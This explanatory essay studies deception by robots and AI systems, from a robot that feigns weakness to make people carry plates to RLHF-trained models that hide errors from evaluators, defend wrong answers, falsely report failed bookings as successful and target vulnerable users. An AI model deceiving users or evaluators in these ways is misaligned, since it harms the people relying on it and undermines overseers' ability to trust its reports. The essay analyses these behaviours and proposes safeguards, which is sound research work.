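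In equilibrium, the defender always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by honestly retreating, because the opponent then attacks. The opponent makes the right choice nine times out of ten and cannot do better. But when the defender is weak, the opponent acts as though the defender were strong, and this case meets the three conditions for deception.

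The rational human with a uniform prior is in much the same position. They think there is a 7/9 chance that the robot's θ is above 1/3, both before it moves and after they see one plate. The bluff keeps them from learning the truth, which two plates would have revealed. Carson's definition covers this because it includes causing someone to persist in a false belief.

It is debatable whether this person has a false belief. If they met many robots drawn from the same prior, 7/9 of those that brought one plate would have θ above 1/3. Their probability is accurate, but they must either get up or stay seated, and Ward and colleagues judge a person's belief by what the person does. The influence is also only partly covert, because the person knows that the robot might be bluffing but not that it is.

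### Can it be right for a robot to deceive?

In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin gave a robot rules for recognizing when a situation warrants deception. Under these rules, the robot's interests must conflict with the other party's, and the robot's outcome must depend on what the other party does. The robot used the rules in a game of hide-and-seek, where it left a false trail.

The plate game meets both conditions, since each player wants the other to carry and gains when the other does. Almost any shared chore meets them too. The conditions help predict when a robot will have a motive to deceive, but they can't show that deception would be right. Arkin and Wagner called for a discussion of whether deceptive robots are appropriate and what rules should constrain them.

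Isaac and Bridewell make a moral case for deceptive robots in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017). They argue that much human deceit is kind or helps people get along, and that a robot incapable of such deceit would fit poorly into social life. They would judge a robot by its ulterior motive, the goal it puts ahead of the norms of honest conversation, rather than by whether its statements are true.

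By that standard, the same single plate could be acceptable in one home and wrong in another. A robot doesn't get tired, so the penalty for effort in its reward stands for something its designer or owner cares about, such as battery life or a patient's exercise. But the person can't judge this motive, because the robot is misleading them about its objective. In the plate game, the robot's reward doesn't include the person's welfare, so Isaac and Bridewell's argument wouldn't excuse it.

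Even a good motive may not be enough to justify manipulation. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation notes that few philosophers think it is wrong only when it harms someone. The entry describes one position in which manipulation is presumed wrong, but some settings remove that presumption entirely. Misdirection in a game is an example, and the people who lost bottles to a deceptive robot arm were playing a game. Elsewhere, a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong, but an honest method that worked as well would still be better.

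Sharkey and Sharkey, in *We Need to Talk about Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), focus on the person deceived. They argue that deception can occur without intent and that it is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They worry most that a robot's appearance and behaviour will make people overestimate what it can do or feel, and so trust it with the care of children or frail older people.

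A robot that feigns weakness causes the opposite error, which can also hurt a vulnerable person. Someone unsteady on their feet might fall while carrying plates that the robot could have carried. But a view based on harm gives little reason to object to the bluff when the person is healthy and the chore is small. Anyone who holds that view also has to decide whether to compare the bluffing robot with an honest one or with no robot.

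### Concealing what the robot is

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the robot misleads people about. External-state deception concerns the world outside the robot. In superficial-state deception, the robot seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden-state deception, it conceals one that it has. Danaher considers hidden-state deception a form of betrayal and wants special protection against it. He doesn't think superficial-state deception is really deception, because in his view, if a robot consistently behaves as if it had some inner state, we should treat it as having that state for ethical purposes.

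The plate-carrying robot belongs in both of the last two groups, since it pretends to have an aversion and conceals its strength. Danaher's point about consistency may help separate the two. A robot that always acted as though θ were 2 would be hard to distinguish from one whose θ really was 2, but the robot was hiding something if it acted that way only until the person had committed to extra work.

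Several features of the plate game support calling this betrayal. The robot knows both objectives, so it can calculate which false belief would benefit it. The person knows only their own objective and can't tell whether the robot has a reason to mislead them, whereas someone haggling at a market at least knows that the seller wants a higher price.

The false belief is also about the robot. If a robot gave a false impression that a cupboard was empty, the person could open it to check. But the person's only evidence of how much the robot dislikes carrying is its behaviour, which the robot controls. A mistake about the robot's objective may also affect later tasks that don't involve plates.

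Finally, people can do worse because they trust the robot. When most robots are good carriers, as under Losey and Sadigh's Boltzmann prior, the trusting human ends 2 points behind the rational human, only because they assume the robot isn't trying to influence them.

### What people say they would accept

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) tested Danaher's three categories on 498 people, who each read one of three stories. In the external-state story, a care robot falsely told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. In the hidden-state story, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor. In the superficial-state story, a robot in a shop falsely complained of pain while moving furniture, prompting a person to ask for someone else to take over.

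People disapproved most of the secret filming and were most accepting of the lie to the patient, which many justified by saying it spared her pain. Their reaction to the robot that pretended to be in pain fell in between.

This is weaker evidence about feigned weakness than the category names suggest. The plate-carrying robot hides an ability, but the hidden-state story was about a camera, and people may have objected mainly to the invasion of privacy. The furniture robot is a much closer match because it also pretended to find a physical job hard and a person ended up doing the work. The three stories also differed in who benefited and how much was at stake, so the study can't isolate the effect of the type of deception.

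In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer found that people readily attributed deceptive intentions to a robot and blamed a lying robot about as much as they blamed a lying human.

### What the rules say

The principles of robotics published by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, came out of a workshop in 2010. They are advice and have no legal force. The fourth principle is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that "instead their machine nature should be transparent".

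A robot that brings one plate to a healthy adult probably doesn't violate this principle, because the person isn't obviously vulnerable and the robot doesn't pretend to be anything but a machine. The principle would apply more clearly if the robot misled a frail user into doing more of the work.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three conditions hold. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

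The robot with the single plate probably meets most of these conditions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a proposal, suggested that a system acts purposefully if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. A robot that computes the person's next belief before choosing how many plates to carry does that. The person also makes a trip to the kitchen that they would not otherwise have made.

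It is less clear whether leaving a plate behind is a deceptive technique. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, published in February 2025, describe such techniques as presenting false or misleading information. The robot uses no words, but its plan works only because the person treats the missing plate as information. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the prohibitions.

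The requirement of significant harm almost certainly rules out the table-setting case, because an extra trip to the kitchen is a minor inconvenience. A robot that feigned weakness around someone recovering from heart surgery could meet it. Article 5(1)(b) might then also apply. It prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Neither prohibition requires intent to cause harm, according to the Act's preamble.

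The preamble also says that these prohibitions should not affect medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. A clinic might therefore be free to use a robot that held back to make patients work harder, but the maker of a household robot that held back to save its battery could not rely on this exception.

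## Does the same pattern appear in AI systems trained on human feedback?

Developers often finish training a language model by rewarding answers that people like, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. This creates the same incentive as the plate game. The system's reward depends on how a person responds, the response depends on what the person believes about the system, and the system can get more reward when that belief is false.

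But the misleading behaviour arises differently. An optimistic robot calculates which human belief will bring it the most reward, but a language model can learn to mislead without doing this. During training, it produces many answers, some of which happen to mislead. If evaluators rate those more highly, training makes similar answers more likely.

### Judging a system by its log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training rewards when evaluators see only part of what a system does. Their evaluator sees an observation o, forms a belief B about which course of events s produced it, and judges the system by the average value of those events. With G(s) for the true value:

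apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

If each course of events always produces the same observation and there is enough feedback, training favours the behaviour with the highest average apparent value, which may not be the one with the highest true value.

In one example, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, and the log then looks the same as if it had stopped after installing the drivers. Hidden failures subtract one more point because the evaluator dislikes them.

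Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure (a total of −5) or never tried to install it (a total of 1), so they value the log at −2.

| Assistant's plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

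Training selects the plan that hides errors, although the evaluator would be better off with honest logging. The evaluator already suspects a hidden failure half the time, but would have to be more than 83 percent sure of one before honest logging looked better.

If the evaluator knew that the assistant always hid its failures, they would read a missing entry as a failure, and the plan would look worth exactly 3. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value always match for an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows how the system behaves, but call this case unrealistic. Like the trusting human, the ordinary evaluators they model don't account for how their own feedback is shaping the system.

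Training can also go wrong when the evaluator is more suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a missing entry means a hidden failure. The best plan is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Training instead favours an assistant that tries CUDA and logs the likely error, which is worth −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to show that it isn't hiding a failure. They call the error-hiding plan deceptive inflation. They prove that if training settles on behaviour that isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't also look best, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

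*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the reward model. In Lang and colleagues' setting, the reward model receives the full record while the evaluator sees only the log, so the reward model learns to give hidden failures the score that the evaluator gave to a clean log. Training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw would remove this mismatch and could, in theory, help it score full records more accurately.

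### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program.

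| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, but the trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics, picked out supportive passages and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before.

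Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators were short of time, though, and the study doesn't show how much an extra hour would have helped. The programming reward came from an automatic test that Wen and colleagues designed to imitate how people check code. Its results matched people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another.

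### False bookings and vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one task, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

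In another task, users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the assistant learned to encourage them and to give the rest appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by the character traits in their background information, and could do so even without any description of users as gullible.

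This is closer to how the optimistic robot uses a model of the person, because the assistant's behaviour depended on how each user was likely to respond. But the researchers had written those responses into the simulation. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn through training to find and exploit such a weakness, but not how many real users have it.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

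A user can also give a misleading rating because they don't yet know how the assistant's advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from the one that Lang and colleagues studied. A shopper might leave a conversation satisfied, give the assistant a top rating, and only later find that the product lacks the feature they wanted.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested small Llama models in a simulated shop before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant had information about each product's features, while the user could see only the price. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, one model claimed the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

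They also estimated what the model internally treated as true, from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions, and compared this with what it told users:

index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, and 1 if its claims and beliefs are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

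Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more harmful too, as the associated loss on the study's scale of how well users' choices turned out rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards.

Not every comparison shows an effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant difference in what it calls faking between public models trained on example answers and those trained on preferences (p = 0.44). The comparison included only six models, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

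Newer experiments also have mixed results. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to maximize their reward on each task. This taught all three to break a rule but didn't reliably make them more deceptive. In a search task, the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1 percent to almost 100 percent. They presented answers from that source as ordinary search results in 5 to 15 percent of cases, up from almost none. In a role-playing task, a user asked the model about a secret aim it had or a mistake it had made. The rate of deception rose from 88 to 93 percent in one model, but fell from 81 to 77 percent in another and from 69 to 31 percent in the third.

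Researchers also test how well finished models can manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. To show that training on human feedback caused a model's manipulative behaviour, a study has to compare the model before and after that training.

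The experiments with the largest effects used small open models and rewards that the researchers chose. They show that feedback training can produce misleading behaviour, but their percentages don't measure how often the leading commercial systems of 2026 mislead people.

### Planned and learned deception

A planning robot misleads people only when it expects to gain, but a trained model may keep misleading them even where it gets no reward for doing so. Liang and colleagues found that their trained models also made more misleading statements when giving general advice and answering political questions, though the increases were much smaller than in the shop.

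The earlier test for intention therefore gives a less clear result for a trained model. A bluffing robot would stop bluffing if it could count on the person's help, but a trained model guaranteed a good rating for its next answer might behave the same way as before, if it is only repeating what earned good ratings in the past. Changing what training rewards does make a difference, as Wen and colleagues' models trained on correctness show.

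Learned deception also depends less on having an accurate model of the person in advance, which the table-pushing robot needed. Feedback training tries out answers and drops those that evaluators dislike, so it can find a trick that works even if nothing in the system represents why. But it can only reinforce tricks that the model happens to produce. Williams and colleagues relied on random sampling to find them, and harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training.

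The two kinds of deception may overlap. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied to a user. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit. This looks like planning, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether the model was being strategic.

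### What carries over to robots

These experiments support part of the worry about robots, which is that they can have an incentive to mislead people. Nobody told the models to mislead, but training on approval taught some of them to do it, and Wen and colleagues showed that it worked on real people. A robot that learned from its users' ratings could pick up misleading habits in the same way, without tracking anyone's beliefs or solving a game.

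The conflict of interest has a different source in the two cases, though. Losey and Sadigh give the robot a reward that differs from the person's. In Lang and colleagues' example, the designers want the system to serve the evaluator, and the conflict arises only because the evaluator's ratings reflect what they can see. A fuller view could remove that conflict, but telling the person at the table how many plates the robot can carry wouldn't change the robot's reward.

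Instructions that create a conflict of interest can also change a model's behavior. Liang and colleagues told existing models, without further training, to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024. This setup is closer to the robot's situation, although the models were answering questions rather than sharing a chore.

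Another difference is that the models mostly misled people about answers, products and bookings, whereas the robot misleads the person about its own objective. The 2026 role-playing task comes closest, because some of the models had a secret aim to hide, but the researchers had given it to them.

Training on approval would also tend to discourage a robot from feigning weakness. The language models earned good ratings by making their work look better than it was, so a household robot trained on ratings would have more reason to hide a broken plate than to leave one in the kitchen to seem less capable. But a rehabilitation robot rewarded for the patient's effort could learn by trial and error that patients work harder when it seems weak.

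## What would stop a robot from exploiting false beliefs?

Losey and Sadigh's conservative robot has no reason to mislead the person, because its plan places no value on changing the person's mind. In the plate game, it scores only 0.4 points less than it would by bluffing.

Conservative planning has a larger drawback when the person starts with a false belief, because the robot assumes the person is right and so doesn't correct them. In the table-pushing simulation, the person and the robot both did worse when the robot was conservative than when it pulled the table backward. Conservative planning keeps the robot from teaching useful lessons as well as misleading ones.

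### Changing what the robot is paid for

A designer could instead give the robot the person's reward, or part of it. Suppose the plate-carrying robot adds w times the person's points to its own. Honest carrying then scores 2.4 + 4w and the bluff scores 2.8 + 2w, so honest carrying scores higher once w is above 0.2. The robot can weight its own points almost five times as heavily as the person's and still carry honestly, because the bluff gains the robot only 0.4 points and loses the person 2.

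This works only if the robot has the person's reward right and whoever pays for the robot is willing to give up what the bluff would have gained. Even a robot that fully shares the person's reward can still have reasons to withhold information, as Sagheb and colleagues show with their opaque robots.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two methods that leave the reward unchanged but restrict how an agent can earn it. The first, called path-specific objectives, trains the agent as if its action had no effect on the other player's decision. In their war game, a weak defender trained this way retreats honestly, because a show of strength never prevents an attack during training.

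But the method also blocks honest influence. In the second game, an informed agent names one of three numbers and a partner bets on which is correct. The agent earns points when the partner bets correctly, though one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Once training removes the agent's effect on the bet, every answer earns it the same number of points, so it learns nothing.

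Their other method, shielding, starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with a policy that scores better and passes a test for deception in every possible situation. It found the best honest policy in both games. Testing every situation is easy in games this small but may be intractable in realistic settings. The designer also needs an honest policy to start from, which for a robot like the plate-carrier could be the conservative plan.

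### A penalty for acting out of character

A softer approach lets the robot depart from its honest behaviour but charges it for doing so. In the two-round load-sharing game, where an honest robot pushes 1/3, call the first push a and subtract a penalty of λ(a − 1/3)² from the robot's total. A robot that plans for a trusting human now maximizes

−(2/3 − a)² − a² − (1 + a)²/8 − λ(a − 1/3)²

which is highest at a = (13 + 8λ)/(51 + 24λ).

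| λ | First push | Person's estimate of θ_r | Robot's total before the penalty | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.255 | 1.46 | −0.431 | −0.518 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 1.29 | −0.433 | −0.493 |
| 10 | 0.320 | 1.06 | −0.440 | −0.456 |
| Honest robot | 0.333 | 1 | −0.444 | −0.444 |

No finite λ makes the robot fully honest, because the gap between its push and the honest push is 4/(51 + 24λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. At a small value such as λ = 1, the robot keeps about 90 percent of what it gained by misleading the person, and the person recovers only a third of what they lost.

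The size of λ therefore matters, but the robot's maker, the obvious party to set it, may benefit from the false belief. A regulator could set λ instead, but would still need to know θ_r, because the honest push depends on it. If the maker falsely declared that θ_r was 2, the honest push would appear to be 0.2, and a large λ would force the robot to keep acting as if θ_r were 2.

### A penalty for the person's mistake

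The designer could penalize the false belief rather than the unusual push by subtracting μ(θ̂ − θ_r)², where θ̂ is the person's estimate after the first round and μ is the size of the penalty. In the game above, both penalties move the robot toward an honest push, because the person takes each push at face value and so learns the truth from an honest one.

The two penalties favor different pushes when the person learns slowly. Suppose the person starts with an estimate of 0 and moves only halfway toward whatever value would explain the push. An honest push of 1/3 raises their estimate to 0.5. A push of 0.2, which would be honest for a robot with θ_r = 2, raises it to 1, the correct value. The penalty on belief error encourages this exaggeration, while the penalty on actions discourages it. But how well a penalty on belief error works depends on the robot's model of what the person believes.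 If the robot has misjudged the person and they learn at once, the same push of 0.2 convinces them that θ_r is 2.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried such a penalty on language models. One model played a seller who knew the true features of a house, such as whether it had a garage, and another played a buyer with no reason to suspect deception. They scored each conversation by

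(error in the buyer's beliefs at the end − error at the start) / number of seller's messages

with a language model reporting what the buyer believed. When 20 people rated 60 conversations from four such tasks for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated more closely with this score (0.79) than with a count of false statements (0.61). That is encouraging for the robot's case, since a robot that leaves a plate in the kitchen makes no false statement to count.

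In the house-selling task, a small Llama model trained to lower this score got 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, although Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider the drop significant. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced the score less, to 0.25, but kept the task reward at 0.52. A larger Llama model told to be truthful still scored 0.75. Because the buyers were also language models, the experiment doesn't show whether human buyers would end up better informed.

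### Committing to a public rule

Each of these remedies changes how the robot plans or the reward it receives. Another remedy lets the robot pursue its own interests but requires it to publish, in advance, the rule it will use to reveal information. Economists study such rules under the name Bayesian persuasion, after the paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent.

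The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and the judge knows these rates. Guilty defendants make up 30 percent of all cases, and wrongly implicated ones make up another 30 percent (3/7 of 70 percent), so when the result points to guilt, she puts the chance of guilt at one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the odds are even, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

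The prosecutor must choose the investigation before seeing its result and report that result honestly, which keeps the judge's beliefs accurate on average. She puts the probability of guilt at 50 percent in 60 percent of cases and at zero in the other 40 percent, which averages to the original 30 percent. A bluffing robot can leave a trusting human with less accurate beliefs, such as certainty about something that is usually false.

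But accurate beliefs don't guarantee that the judge benefits. She decides correctly in 70 percent of cases, convicting all the guilty and acquitting 4/7 of the innocent. She would be right just as often if she ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone.

### Nudges at a junction

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, applied the idea to a self-driving car that reaches a junction at the same time as a human driver. The car intends either to go or to stop, and it can signal by nudging forward. It gains whenever the driver is careful, whatever it intends to do itself. In their simulation, these are the driver's payoffs:

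| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver drives recklessly | −3 | 1 |
| Driver goes only if the way is clear | 0 | −1 |

The driver at first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the car will go. With these payoffs, being careful is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 40 percent.

Peng and colleagues add a trust level, t, between 0 and 1, because a driver may not take the car's signals at face value:

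driver's belief = (1 − t) × belief before the signal + t × belief by Bayes' rule

Even a signal that proved the car would go could raise this driver's belief only to 0.2 + 0.8t, which reaches 0.4 when t is 0.25. Below that level of trust, no signal can persuade the driver to be careful. In general, if p is the chance that the car will go and r is the driver's loss in a collision,

minimum trust = (2(1 − p) − rp) / ((1 − p)(r + 2))

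The formula applies when the driver would be reckless without a signal. The required trust falls as a collision becomes worse or more likely.

If the driver can be persuaded, the car nudges every time it means to go and sometimes when it means to stop. In the second case, it nudges as often as it can while leaving the driver just willing to be careful. At a trust level of 0.6, it nudges 22 percent of the times it means to stop.

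In a simulated hour with eight self-driving cars and eight human-driven ones on a figure-eight track, cars following this rule had no collisions, and drivers were careful in 38 percent of encounters. Cars that never signalled avoided collisions too, but they did so by always giving way, which caused congestion. Cars that wrongly assumed full trust used too small a nudge, which drivers ignored. The cars went ahead anyway, and 20 percent of encounters ended in a collision.

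The simulated drivers had exactly the trust level that the car assumed, and no people took part. The rule leaves little room for error because it brings drivers only to the point where both choices look equally good. If trust were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the driver's belief after a nudge would be slightly too low, at 0.38, and the collisions would return. A car could leave a margin by bluffing less often.

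### Is this free of manipulation?

Peng and colleagues present their rule as a way to guide drivers without manipulating them. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same mathematics but speak openly of manipulation. They ask whether a sender can still gain when the receiver knows that he chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit".

The argument for the claim is that the rule is public. A driver who knows how often the car bluffs isn't being influenced covertly, and on average draws the right conclusion from each nudge. However, the car sizes its nudge so that a driver who has never heard of the rule reaches the same belief by intuition. This makes the signal more credible, but it also means the rule would work just as well if nobody published it.

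The payoffs show who benefits. The following figures are for drivers who respond as the model predicts:

| When the car nudges | Encounters in which the driver is careful | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it will go | 20% | 0.80 |
| By the rule, with trust at 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.45 |
| By the rule, with full trust | 50% | 0.20 |

A driver who ignored every signal and always drove recklessly would also average 0.20. So the fully trusting driver, like the judge, gains nothing from the information. The more sceptical driver does better because the car can't bluff as often without losing its influence.

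The bluffs don't prevent any collisions in this model either. A collision happens only if both vehicles proceed, and the car bluffs only when it is going to stop. An honest car that nudged only when it meant to go would be just as safe. Careful driving may have other benefits on a real road, such as for pedestrians, but the model doesn't include them.

A nudge from a car that plans to stop is also deceptive under Ward and colleagues' definition. The car nudges only to make the driver careful, and the driver acts as if the car will go when it plans to stop. Nearly half of the nudges under the rule are of this kind. Publishing the rule removes the secrecy but not these individual deceptions, just as a bluff in poker is still deceptive even though everyone knows that players bluff.

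Something must also hold the car to its rule, because once it intends to stop, it would always gain by nudging. No driver can detect a change from 22 percent to 50 in one encounter, but an inspector could by comparing the car's logged intentions with its nudges over many encounters. This is easier than finding out what drivers believed, which is an advantage of a public rule.

### Warning people

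The remaining remedies try to change what people know instead of changing the robot. The simplest is to tell people that the robot may be choosing its actions to influence what they think. In theory, this turns a trusting human into a rational one, but that protects them only if they already had reason to think the robot was a good carrier.

*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025) tested such a warning in a virtual-reality driving simulator. A self-driving car displayed a red arrow to signal that it would go first and a green arrow to signal that it would yield. Each of the 24 participants encountered the car with no display, with a display that was always truthful, and with one that could give a false signal when the car calculated that this would help both sides. The researchers warned half of the participants beforehand that the display might be false.

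The warned drivers rated their trust in the truthful display at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 8.3 among unwarned drivers, because the warning gave them no way to know which signals were false. With either display, they also got through the junction more slowly than with no display. But they kept a larger gap from the truthful car than unwarned drivers did, so the warning may also have made them safer. The unwarned drivers trusted the truthful and false displays almost equally (8.3 and 8.1), which suggests that people can't be relied on to notice false signals by themselves.

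More specific disclosures have worked better, though the evidence comes from chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3.

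The plain label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but people can see that the machine carrying plates is a robot. A useful notice would say that the robot's makers designed it to get people to carry more.

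The fuller disclosure only halved the effect, and it may work less well as people get used to it. It also made participants think less of the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives sponsors a reason to omit the disclosure or word it misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that disclosed a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's hidden goal with the interface and 15.3 points without it. The equivalent for a robot would be a light that came on whenever the robot did less than it would have if the person weren't watching. The software controlling the light would need access to the robot's planner, and the robot's maker would have to let the light signal this accurately.

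### Checking what people believe

An audit of belief would ask people what they think the robot is trying to do and compare their answers with its actual objective. Losey and Sadigh's pendulum survey did this on a small scale. Asking only whether people understood the tipping robot would not have revealed their doubts about its goal.

Asking people whether they are satisfied is also a weak safeguard. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants made financial decisions with the help of an AI agent. Depending on the version, 79 to 87 percent of those with a covertly manipulative agent found it helpful, compared with 98 percent of those with a neutral agent. Between 13 and 29 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

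Trust ratings are more informative when people can see that a robot is tricking them. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate several kinds of trust in an ice cream robot, and the teasing version scored lower for transparency and benevolence but slightly higher for competence. A single trust score could have hidden that difference. But the teasing was obvious, and a robot that feigns weakness tries to hide its deception.

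None of these studies asked people to estimate a robot's reward parameter and then checked their answers against the robot's code. This would be possible for a planner like Losey and Sadigh's, because θ_r is a number an inspector could read, but a robot trained on ratings may have no such number.

An auditor could get round this by asking about behaviour. The auditor would ask the person at the table to predict how many plates the robot would bring if nobody could help it, then run the robot in an empty room. A trusting human who had seen the bluff would predict one plate, but the robot would bring two. The test fails if the robot can recognise it, since a robot that expected to lose its helper for bringing two plates could bring one there as well.
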